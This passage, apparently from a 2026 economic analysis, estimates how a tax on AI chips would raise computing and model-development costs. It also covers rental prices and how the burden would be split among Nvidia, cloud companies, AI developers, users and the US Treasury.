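The formula assumes that the owner replaces equipment as often as before, but a tax gives the owner a reason to keep old chips longer. This hardly matters for a small tax, because an owner that has already chosen the cheapest time to replace its chips saves almost nothing by moving the date slightly. Under a 50% tax, keeping chips longer could save a noticeable amount, in which case the formula would overstate the rise in cost.

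It also assumes that the mix of hardware stays the same. Under a tax on GPUs alone, buyers might spend more on networking or memory to get more work out of each GPU, which would again make the true increase smaller. But Nvidia could raise the price of the untaxed parts of the rack, which would increase Z.

The last assumption is that lenders charge the same interest on a larger purchase.

### A 10% tax worked through

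Servers are 60% of the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site that Epoch AI modeled, and AI chips are about 60% of the price of a server, so chips are about 36% of the site's yearly cost. This is a little below the 40% central estimate for data centers in general, but using Epoch AI's site allows every result to be stated in dollars. AI chips would account for about $12.6 billion of the site's $38 billion construction and equipment budget and $3.1 billion of its $8.5 billion yearly cost.

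A 10% tax that Nvidia passes on in full adds $1.26 billion to the purchase. At a capital recovery factor of 0.24, that comes to about $0.3 billion a year, or 3.6% of the total.

If the tax covered whole servers, the relevant share would be 60% and the cost of computing would rise by 6%. If it also covered networking equipment, the cost would rise by 6.8%. These figures assume that the makers of the other parts also pass on the tax in full.

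If demand is linear, the increase is much smaller. When a chip's gross margin is 75%, a 10% tax has the same effect on its price as a rise in production cost equal to 2.5% of the price. The seller passes on half of that, which raises the chip's price by 1.25% and the cost of compute by 0.45%.

The percentage increase in the cost of developing a model equals the increase in computing costs multiplied by computing's share of the total. If staff account for 30% to 49% of development costs, roughly the range that Cottier and colleagues found for four older models, the full 3.6% increase in computing costs raises the total by 1.8% to 2.5%. In the newer company data, computing is about two-thirds of research spending, so the total rises by 2.4%.

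For a developer that rents compute, the increase depends on how the cloud company sets its price. If a quarter of the rent is the cloud company's profit and it adds only its extra cost to the bill, a fully passed-on 10% tax raises the rent by 2.7% and development costs by 1.8%. If the cloud company instead keeps its percentage margin, the rent rises by the full 3.6%.

The method that Cottier and colleagues used for single training runs gives a somewhat higher figure. It charges the run for the value its chips lose during training:

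cost of chips ≈ value at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chips lose value. The chip cost is proportional to the purchase price, so a 10% increase in the price raises it by 10%. Chips made up 44% of the total cost in that study, excluding the building, so the total would rise by 4.4%.

### Results by tax rate

The table shows the rise in the cost of computing when chips make up 36% of that cost. The first four columns of results are for an ad valorem tax at the given rate. The last column is for a specific tax that initially equals the same percentage of the chip's price.

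| Tax rate | Shortage, with the price already matching demand to supply | Straight-line demand, no shortage | Full pass-through | Memory-shock ratio, ad valorem tax | Memory-shock ratio, specific tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.45% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 0% | 1.1% | 9.0% | 5.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.3% | 18% | 10% | 41% |

The two memory-shock columns assume that Nvidia would raise its price by $2.26 for each dollar of added cost, the ratio implied by its planned 2027 prices and margin forecasts. Under this assumption, only the specific tax leads to over-shifting, because 2.26 times the 2.5% cost increase from a 10% ad valorem tax is 5.65%, which is less than the tax.

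The lower rows of the last column are the least reliable part of the table. Nvidia's costs in the memory shock rose by about 7% of the original price, so applying the same ratio to a 50% tax extrapolates far beyond anything Nvidia has done. Growing demand probably also explains some of the planned price increases, so even the upper rows are too high for a tax alone.

The zero increases hold at all four tax rates in the earlier example, where the elasticity of demand was 2. With an elasticity of 1.5, the seller would absorb the full tax only up to a rate of 33%. A 50% tax would then raise the chip's price by about 2% and the cost of computing by 0.75%.

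If Nvidia is rationing chips, the full pass-through column applies instead of the shortage column, as long as the price with tax stays below the clearing price. In the earlier rationing example, the price could rise by one-third before reaching that limit. A 50% tax would therefore raise the cost of computing by 12%, compared with 18% in the table.

A 10% tax passed on in full would add 3.9% with Rubin systems if it covered only the GPUs, and 7.8% if it covered all the computing equipment. With Blackwell systems, it would add 3.6% and 6.8%.

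### The same results in dollars

A billion dollars, a round figure for a large training run, would pay for about six weeks of computing at Epoch AI's whole site. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would reach that cost by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million and assumed that costs would keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

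The table assumes that the developer owns its hardware.

| Tax | Response | Extra cost to equip the site | Extra yearly cost | Extra cost of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Straight-line demand | $0.16 billion | $0.04 billion | $4.5 million |
| 10% | Full pass-through | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $36 million |
| 10%, specific | Memory-shock ratio | $2.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $81 million |
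| 25% | Straight-line demand | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion | $11 million |
| 25% | Full pass-through | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $90 million |
| 50% | Full pass-through | $6.3 billion | $1.5 billion | $180 million |

In the first row, the government would collect about $1.2 billion in tax on the site's chips, but the owner would pay only $0.16 billion more for them. The tax collected on a site's chips is therefore a poor guide to how much the site's computing costs would rise.

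The extra $36 million for a $1 billion training run also understates how much the tax would add to the cost of developing a new model. If the final run were 10% of the developer's research computing, the developer would spend $10 billion on research computing in all, and the tax would add $360 million.

### Short-run and long-run rents

The formula gives the cost of supplying computing from new chips. Rental prices can stay far above that cost for years, and a tax on new chips might not raise them at first.

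Epoch AI's model and a conversion from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) give a long-run cost per GPU-hour. According to SemiAnalysis, 100 megawatts supports about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, so a gigawatt would support about 480,000. Dividing Epoch AI's annual cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt by the number of GPU-hours in a year gives $2.02 per GPU-hour, if every GPU is rented around the clock. With full pass-through, a 10% tax adds 7 cents. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI's costs are for the slightly older GB200.

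Hourly rents are several times higher. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from early December, cites an index from the data company Ornn in which rents for Nvidia's B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. It notes that SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise. It also says that cloud companies recover the cost of their chips in about nine months. That fits the rent, since nine months at $8.92 an hour comes to $58,600, about the price of a B200 and its share of a server.

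At that rent, a 10% tax on a $40,000 chip would equal 19 days of the buyer's income from the chip. A cloud company would have little reason to cancel its order, so the number of chips available for rent would stay the same, and so would the rent.

When rents are close to cost, however, a tax could raise them before the market has fully adjusted, by leading cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract was only $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and it rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices early in 2026 by far more than their component costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. It thinks this made the shortage of rental capacity worse.

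That would require the chips to go unsold or arrive late. If other buyers took them, total capacity would have been about the same. SemiAnalysis doesn't say what happened to the servers. It also arranges rental deals, so it hears most from people struggling to find capacity.

In the long run, rents have to cover the cost of new chips or companies will stop buying them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. If that continued, chips bought after a tax began would make up about 62% of capacity within a year and 85% within two. Rents could therefore adjust quickly once supply had caught up with demand. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, capacity would have to be 1.8% smaller than without the tax for rents to be 3.6% higher. At this rate of growth, a 3% cut in one year's chip purchases would be enough.

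The tax would also raise the cost of using old chips. A company renting out untaxed H100s could charge more because new chips, its customers' alternative, would cost more. Even a developer training on chips it bought before the tax would face a higher opportunity cost, since it would give up more rent by using them itself.

A tax would probably raise prices in new long-term contracts before it raised one-year rents. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, often for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts. Most of these contracts lock in a yearly return in the teens for the cloud company, and a company with a target return bases its price on what the cluster will cost.

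Anthropic has $895.4 billion of long-term computing commitments, according to Rijo, and it also spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in a single quarter. A tax could raise the cost of the long-term commitments within months if the contracts let cloud companies add new taxes to the bill. The cost of short-term capacity would follow market prices.

Rents could also fall to cost sooner than the B200 figures suggest. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned some of them. Brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*) that some AI startups were quietly trying to find other users for capacity they had reserved. If this became a glut, rents could drop below the cost of new chips. A tax would then reduce chip purchases, but it would not raise rents until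 the surplus was gone.

### What a developer with a fixed budget loses

When the cost of computing rises by a fraction x, the same money buys a fraction x/(1 + x) less of it, so a 3.6% increase means 3.5% less computing. At full pass-through, a 25% tax would reduce the computing the developer can buy by 8.3%, and a 50% tax would reduce it by 15%. With straight-line demand, the 50% tax would reduce it by only 2.2%.

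By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. If its rents rose by 3.6%, that money would buy what $48.3 billion buys now.

A tax could reduce computing for research by a larger percentage than computing overall. A developer can't easily cut the computing it uses to serve its users, so the whole reduction may come from research and training. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If computing had cost 3.6% more, and Anthropic had served the same requests without raising its total spending of $6.8 billion, it could have bought 5.8% less computing for research. If a 25% tax had been fully passed on, computing would have cost 9% more, and Anthropic could have bought 14% less for research.

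The real reduction would probably be smaller, because developers' budgets are not fixed. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and a company growing that fast could cover a 3.6% cost increase by raising slightly more money.

### How the tax compares with current trends

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has been falling 13-fold a year. For example, answering a question from a test of PhD-level science at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the longer version of the study, covers five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill.

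One way to compare a tax with trends like this is to calculate how long the trend takes to offset it. If a quantity changes by a factor of g each year, a cost increase of x delays it by ln(1 + x)/ln(g) years. For example, a 3.6% increase in the cost of computing would delay a 13-fold yearly fall by five days.

The other rates in the table are Epoch AI's estimates of how fast training compute and spending are growing and how fast chips are improving. The comparisons assume that the tax is passed on in full. The last row compares the trend with the rise in the chip's price, and the other rows compare it with the rise in the cost of compute.

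| Trend | Change per year | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score | Falls 13-fold | 5 days | 24 days |
| Computing used to train frontier models | Grows 5-fold | 8 days | 38 days |
| Cost of training frontier models | Grows 3.5-fold | 10 days | 48 days |
| Chip performance per dollar | Grows 49% | 3 months | 1 year |

The 13-fold figure makes a tax look smallest, but it is the least relevant to frontier training. It measures the falling price of results that were impressive a year or two ago. Frontier developers don't keep those savings, because they keep spending more. The figure is also based on the prices AI companies charge, which can fall because the companies accept lower profits. The decline slows as a level of performance gets older. Two years after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls 4.7-fold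 a year, and a 10% tax would delay that decline by eight days.

Chip performance per dollar is the measure of progress most comparable to a tax on chips. By this measure, a 50% tax would cancel about a year of progress. Buyers would notice a tax more in a year without a new generation of chips, because progress is uneven. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell replaced older chips.

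Describing a permanent tax as a delay of a few days can also mislead, because computing would remain 3.6% more expensive than without the tax, however fast its cost fell. A developer in a country without the tax would keep that cost advantage every year.

Changes in rents during 2026 were much larger than anything a 10% tax would cause. The B200's rent rose 40% in three months, and SpaceX's reported cut was 29%. Token prices fell over the same year. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A 3.6% change in the cost of computing would be very hard to see in either rents or token prices.

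### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the 3.6% result for a 10% tax and changes one input at a time, with the most important first.

| Input | Range | Rise in the cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | None, to the memory-shock ratio for a specific tax | 0% to 8.1% |
| What the tax covers | AI chips only, to all servers and networking | 3.6% to 6.8% |
| Chips' share of the server's price | 50% to 75% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
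| Cloud company's profit, if it adds only its extra cost | One-third of the rent, to none | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| Equipment life | Seven years to three | 3.2% to 4.2% |
| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | 15 cents to 8.34 cents | 3.4% to 3.6% |
| Cost of capital | 15% to 6.4% | 3.5% to 3.6% |

Pass-through affects the answer more than any factor below it. Better data on server prices or electricity would change the answer by at most about a percentage point, while choosing between two plausible demand curves can change it severalfold. Under an ad valorem tax, the range for pass-through is narrower, from zero to 3.6%, unless Nvidia responds even more strongly than it did to higher memory costs.

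In the straight-line case, Nvidia's gross margin has a modest effect on how much a tax would raise the cost of computing. A 10% ad valorem tax would raise that cost by 0.5% at the 72.5% margin Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, and by 0.3% at the 84% margin Epoch AI estimates for a bare B200 priced at $40,000.

The cost of capital is at the bottom of the table even though it has a large effect on the cost of computing. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company, pays 7% interest on most of its debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want returns of 15% to 16%. If the owner of Epoch AI's site had to earn 15% on all of its capital instead of 6.4%, the yearly cost would rise from $8.5 billion to about $10.7 billion. A chip tax would have to be more than 70%, at full pass-through, to cause as large an increase. But the tax's percentage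 effect would barely change, because a higher cost of capital makes the building more expensive along with the chips.

Similarly, shortening equipment life from seven years to three nearly doubles the site's yearly cost, but it raises the effect of a 10% tax on chips only from 3.2% to 4.2%.

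## Which companies, investors and users end up paying?

While chips are scarce, cloud companies and AI developers would probably bear most of any tax that Nvidia added to its prices, because scarcity sets the rents and token prices they can charge. Once chips are plentiful, Nvidia's shareholders would bear most of an ad valorem tax and users would pay a little of it. In both cases, lower profits would reduce income tax receipts, offsetting part of the revenue from the chip tax.

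### Markups on top of markups

The companies between Nvidia and an AI developer can add to a cost increase or absorb some of it. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a foreign server maker pays Nvidia $40,000 for a chip and charges an American data center owner $50,000 for it inside a server. Suppose the owner is a cloud company that collects $100,000 in rent over the chip's life, and Nvidia passes on a 20% tax in full. The server maker then pays $48,000 for the chip.

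| How both companies respond | Server price per chip | Total rent | Rise in rent per $1 of tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $50,000 | $100,000 | – |
| Keep their percentage markups | $60,000 | $120,000 | $2.50 |
| Add only their extra cost | $58,000 | $108,000 | $1.00 |
| Pass on half of their extra cost | $54,000 | $102,000 | $0.25 |

If the server maker and the cloud company set their markups as percentages, the developer pays $20,000 more, of which the government gets $8,000. If they lose no business, the server maker keeps $2,000 of the rest and the cloud company keeps $10,000. The rent still rises by only 20%, the same as the tax rate.

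The last two rows match the earlier results for close competition and for a monopolist facing straight-line demand. When memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, which SemiAnalysis attributes to a wish to protect their margins against further increases. They would have less reason to do this under a tax at a known rate.

### How much can cloud companies absorb?

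Cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips have little profit to spare. CoreWeave had operating income of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the September 2026 quarter, a margin of 6% (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Interest cost it another $846 million, and it lost $709 million overall. CoreWeave's preferred measure, which excludes share-based pay, puts its operating margin above 10%.

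CoreWeave plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion this year, about the cost of the one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model. If it divides that money as the model does, a 10% tax passed on in full would add $1.3 billion, or $0.3 billion a year over the equipment's life. That annual cost is nearly a quarter of the adjusted operating income CoreWeave expects for 2026, and each further year of purchases would add a similar amount.

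These thin margins partly reflect old contracts. The average length of CoreWeave's contracts rose from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so much of its revenue comes from rents it agreed to before the 2026 shortage. New contracts are probably more profitable.

Long contracts could also leave CoreWeave paying a new tax. It had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September. At the September quarter's rate, its existing capacity would earn about $73 billion over five years, so at least $59 billion of the contracted revenue depends on capacity it had not yet put into service. If the rents are fixed, CoreWeave hasn't bought the chips when a 10% tax begins, and Nvidia passes on the full tax, it would cost CoreWeave around $2 billion over the life of those contracts.

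Little is public about whether such contracts let the cloud company raise its price. Tax clauses in commercial contracts usually cover taxes on the sale itself, such as sales tax. CoreWeave would pay a chip excise through higher hardware prices, so it would need a broader clause to pass the increase on to customers. Cloud companies could probably insist on one in new contracts, since the shortage already lets them demand higher rents and larger prepayments. CoreWeave alone expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months.

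The hyperscalers have far more profit, but they are spending it. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the September quarter. If that trend holds, they would have to cover a tax by borrowing, buying fewer chips or spending less elsewhere.

### Why rents rose in 2026

Several cloud companies raised prices in 2026 as hardware became more expensive. In January, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, raised the price of reserving a server with eight H200 GPUs in advance from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. A further 20% increase in the summer took the price to $47.76, 38% more than at the start of the year. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, raised its pay-as-you-go GPU rates by 17% to 21% from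 October, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* argues that scarcity lets cloud companies pass higher costs straight on to customers. The H200 is a weak example, because the cost of a chip that AWS already owns doesn't change when memory prices rise. The two increases bring in about $14,400 more a year for each fully rented GPU, while a 20% tax on a new $40,000 chip, passed on in full, would cost the buyer only $1,920 a year. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* says that AWS updates these prices according to supply and demand. AWS seems to have charged more because customers would pay more, which it could have done without any rise in costs.

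Cloud companies may still be charging less than customers would pay. SemiAnalysis found on-demand GPUs of every type sold out in early 2026, and providers change those prices only occasionally. A tax could prompt them to raise rental prices to a level customers would already have accepted, much as it could prompt Nvidia to raise its chip prices.

The French company OVHcloud comes closer to passing on costs. It raised prices by up to 87% and blamed component costs, according to *Grand prix* (Sayer, 2026). Existing customers had to pay the higher prices too, so at least some cloud contracts allow repricing. But the increases covered general computing servers, which are mostly not AI hardware.

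The increases were also larger for newer chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median for the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Few of the newest chips were available to rent in 2024, so some of the increase in their median reflects more expensive models joining the list.

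### Renters, long contracts and Google

How much a tax costs a developer depends on how it gets its computing power. A developer that rents for a few months pays the market rent, while one with a fixed-price contract pays nothing extra until it needs more capacity.

Google would pay the tax on both its own TPUs and the Nvidia chips it buys. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue, or roughly $18 billion. Google rents out some of these chips, so the figures don't show how it divides its own training between the two kinds. It gets its TPUs through Broadcom, and a tax authority could base the tax on Broadcom's price, although that price leaves out Google's own design work.

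If the tax exempted in-house chips, Google could train on TPUs without paying it, while a developer that depended on Nvidia could not. If the tax covered them, TPU costs could rise by a larger percentage than GPU costs. Suppose a GPU and a TPU each cost $12,000 to make, and the GPU sells for $40,000 and the TPU for $24,000. A 20% ad valorem tax has the same effect as raising either chip's production cost by $2,400. If both sellers raise their prices by that amount, the GPU's price rises by 6% and the TPU's by 10%. But Broadcom negotiates with one very large customer, so the monopoly formulas may describe its pricing poorly.

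### Do computing costs reach users?

A tax on AI chips affects the price of using a model mainly through the cost of serving it. Each request uses computing power, so higher serving costs give the developer a reason to charge more. Training costs the same however many people use the finished model, so the tax on chips used for training comes out of the developer's profits at first. It reaches users later if developers train fewer or smaller models and face less competition.

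Prices in 2026 don't clearly show developers passing higher GPU rents on to users. Rents for new GPUs rose steeply, yet OpenAI cut its token prices over the summer. Developers may still have passed on some of the increase, because better software and smaller models made tokens cheaper to produce, and token prices might have fallen further if rents hadn't risen.

Subscription prices are an even less reliable sign of whether customers bear the tax. A developer can recover its costs without raising the monthly fee by tightening usage limits or sending more requests to a cheaper model, so customers get less for the same price.

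In the September quarter, Anthropic had revenue of about $16.9 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so customers covered 97% of its operating costs and investors covered the rest. A 10% chip tax that raised its rents by 2.7% would add about $270 million to its computing costs of nearly $10 billion. Anthropic could recover that by raising its prices by 1.6%, if it lost no customers. If it didn't raise prices, its loss would grow by almost half.

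Investors could probably cover such a loss for some time. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Users might also accept higher prices, because AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, according to SemiAnalysis. But a developer that raised prices when its rivals didn't would risk losing users to them.

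### What a small developer faces

The shortage costs a small developer much more than a 10% tax would. AWS charges $12.36 an hour for a reserved B200 in most regions, about six times the long-run cost of a similar GPU, estimated earlier at $2.02. A 10% tax, if fully passed on, would add only 7 cents to that $2.02.

Small developers also struggle to find chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100 or H200 GPUs, half of the providers it asked had none left. Longer contracts offer more security, but developers have been agreeing to pay more than 20% up front, which is over $10 million on a $50 million contract. Large AI labs can have a hyperscaler sign the contract with a smaller cloud company and resell them the computing power. The hyperscaler's credit rating lowers the cloud company's borrowing costs.

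Small developers and most of the cloud companies they rent from also can't threaten to switch to in-house chips. If in-house chips were exempt from a tax, Nvidia might absorb part of it only for its largest customers.

### Shareholders at home and abroad

If the tax reduced profits at Nvidia or the hyperscalers, American investors would bear most of the loss. Index funds, pension funds and other US institutions, together with founders and employees, hold most of the shares. Foreign investors own somewhat less than a fifth of the US stock market. Each dollar of the tax that Nvidia bears would lower its federal income tax by 21 cents, so its shareholders would lose 79 cents. If foreign investors own 20% of Nvidia, they would lose 16 cents of that and American investors would lose 63 cents.

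The burden moves abroad if Nvidia can pass the tax back to its suppliers. In the earlier example of scarce memory, the three memory makers, two of them South Korean, bore half of a 20% ad valorem tax and all of an $8,000 specific tax. But a company's location only roughly indicates who loses, because foreigners own about half of SK Hynix and most of TSMC, and many of those owners are American funds.

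Buyers in the taxing countries bear more of a tax when few countries adopt it. The earlier example of a tax in one country, with total output fixed, extends to any group of countries. If the taxing countries normally buy a fraction w of the chips and the tax is t per chip, buyers there pay (1 − w)t more per chip and buyers elsewhere pay wt less. Only these price changes keep total sales equal to output.

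| Taxing countries' share of chip purchases | Share of the tax their buyers bear | Rise in their price from an $8,000 tax | Fall in the price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | $7,600 | $400 |
| 30% | 70% | $5,600 | $2,400 |
| 70% | 30% | $2,400 | $5,600 |
| 100% | None | None | – |

A small country that hoped to tax Nvidia's profits would therefore mostly tax its own data centers. If all the major buyers acted together, Nvidia would have nowhere else to sell and would bear the tax. The United States might be less keen on such an agreement than its partners, since most of Nvidia's shareholders are American.

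The difference is smaller when Nvidia can expand output. It could then set a separate price in each country, because selling a chip in one would no longer mean giving up a sale in another. Buyers could still move to other countries, because a chip tax in one country would not cover data centers elsewhere. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy quotes Tax Foundation economists who warn that two Senate plans to limit data center deductions could drive investment overseas for the same reason.

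### How official estimates treat an excise

Companies can deduct an excise from their taxable income, so the government gains less than it collects. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimates revenue for Congress, calls the difference the income and payroll tax offset. Its *New Income and Payroll Tax Offsets to Changes in Excise Tax Revenues* (2021) gives 25% as the long-time standard. At that rate, a chip tax that collected $10 billion would increase total federal revenue by $7.5 billion. The Tax Policy Center's *Who bears the burden of federal excise taxes?* uses about 22%.

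According to the committee's explanation of the method, published by Tax Notes, producers of a good in fixed supply bear the whole tax, and their loss reduces some mix of profits and wages. Nvidia's loss would come nearly all from profits, so payroll taxes would hardly change. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's US pre-tax income at about $120 billion for the year to January 2026, so the company has plenty of taxable income to reduce.

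A standard rate fits less well when other companies bear the tax:

- If South Korean memory makers earn less, the United States loses very little income tax.
- A profitable cloud company can deduct the higher price of its chips immediately under current rules for equipment, so the Treasury feels the loss at once.
- An AI developer that makes a loss pays no income tax to begin with, and its extra costs reduce revenue only if it later becomes profitable.

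The offset on a chip tax could therefore be well below 25% in its first years.

Official tables of which households bear a tax would be less accurate. According to the Tax Policy Center, the Joint Committee on Taxation and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assign excise taxes entirely to consumers of the taxed goods. Households don't buy AI data center chips, but according to an older description of CBO's method, taxes on goods that businesses buy are spread across households in proportion to their total consumption. Under that method, a chip tax that reduced Nvidia's profits would appear in the tables as a burden on people buying food and clothing.

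CBO treats the corporate income tax differently, assigning 75% to capital income and 25% to labor income. With a 75% margin and exponential demand, Nvidia would bear 71 cents of each dollar of a 20% ad valorem tax. Treating those 71 cents like corporate income tax would assign 54 cents to owners of capital and 18 cents to workers, leaving 29 cents to assign by consumption. This split may still assign too much to workers, because a tax on unusually high profits discourages less investment than a tax on ordinary profits.

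The Treasury and the Tax Policy Center use a method that suits chips better. They assign most of an excise tax to wages and to profits above a normal return on savings, then adjust for how much of the taxed product each household buys. But spreading the burden across profits and wages in general would still assign too much of it to workers.

### Two ways to divide a dollar of tax

Both examples use a 20% ad valorem tax adopted by all the major buyers, and both leave out the profit lost on canceled sales.

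In the first, chips are scarce and Nvidia charges $34,500 for a chip with a clearing price of $40,000. As in the earlier rationing example, buyers bear 82.5 cents of each dollar of tax and Nvidia bears 17.5 cents. The buyers are profitable cloud companies. They rent out half the chips at market rates, which don't change, and half under new contracts priced to cover their costs, so they and the AI developers split the 82.5 cents equally. Users pay nothing because the tax doesn't change the supply of computing power.

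In the second case, factories can expand and demand is exponential. Nvidia bears 71 cents, and competing cloud companies pass the other 29 cents on to developers. The developers spend 60% of their computing budget on research and 40% on serving, roughly as Anthropic did in 2025, and recover only the serving part from users. The table assumes that Nvidia and the cloud companies pay income tax at 21%, and that the developers make losses and pay none.

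| Who bears it | Scarce chips | Ample chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's shareholders | 14 cents | 56 cents |
| Cloud companies' owners | 33 cents | none |
| AI developers' investors | 41 cents | 17 cents |
| Users | none | 11 cents |
| US Treasury, through lower income tax | 12 cents | 15 cents |

The second column adds up to 99 cents because of rounding. The first column depends heavily on Nvidia's starting price. If Nvidia already charged $40,000, it would bear the whole dollar or share it with the memory makers, and cloud companies and developers would pay nothing.
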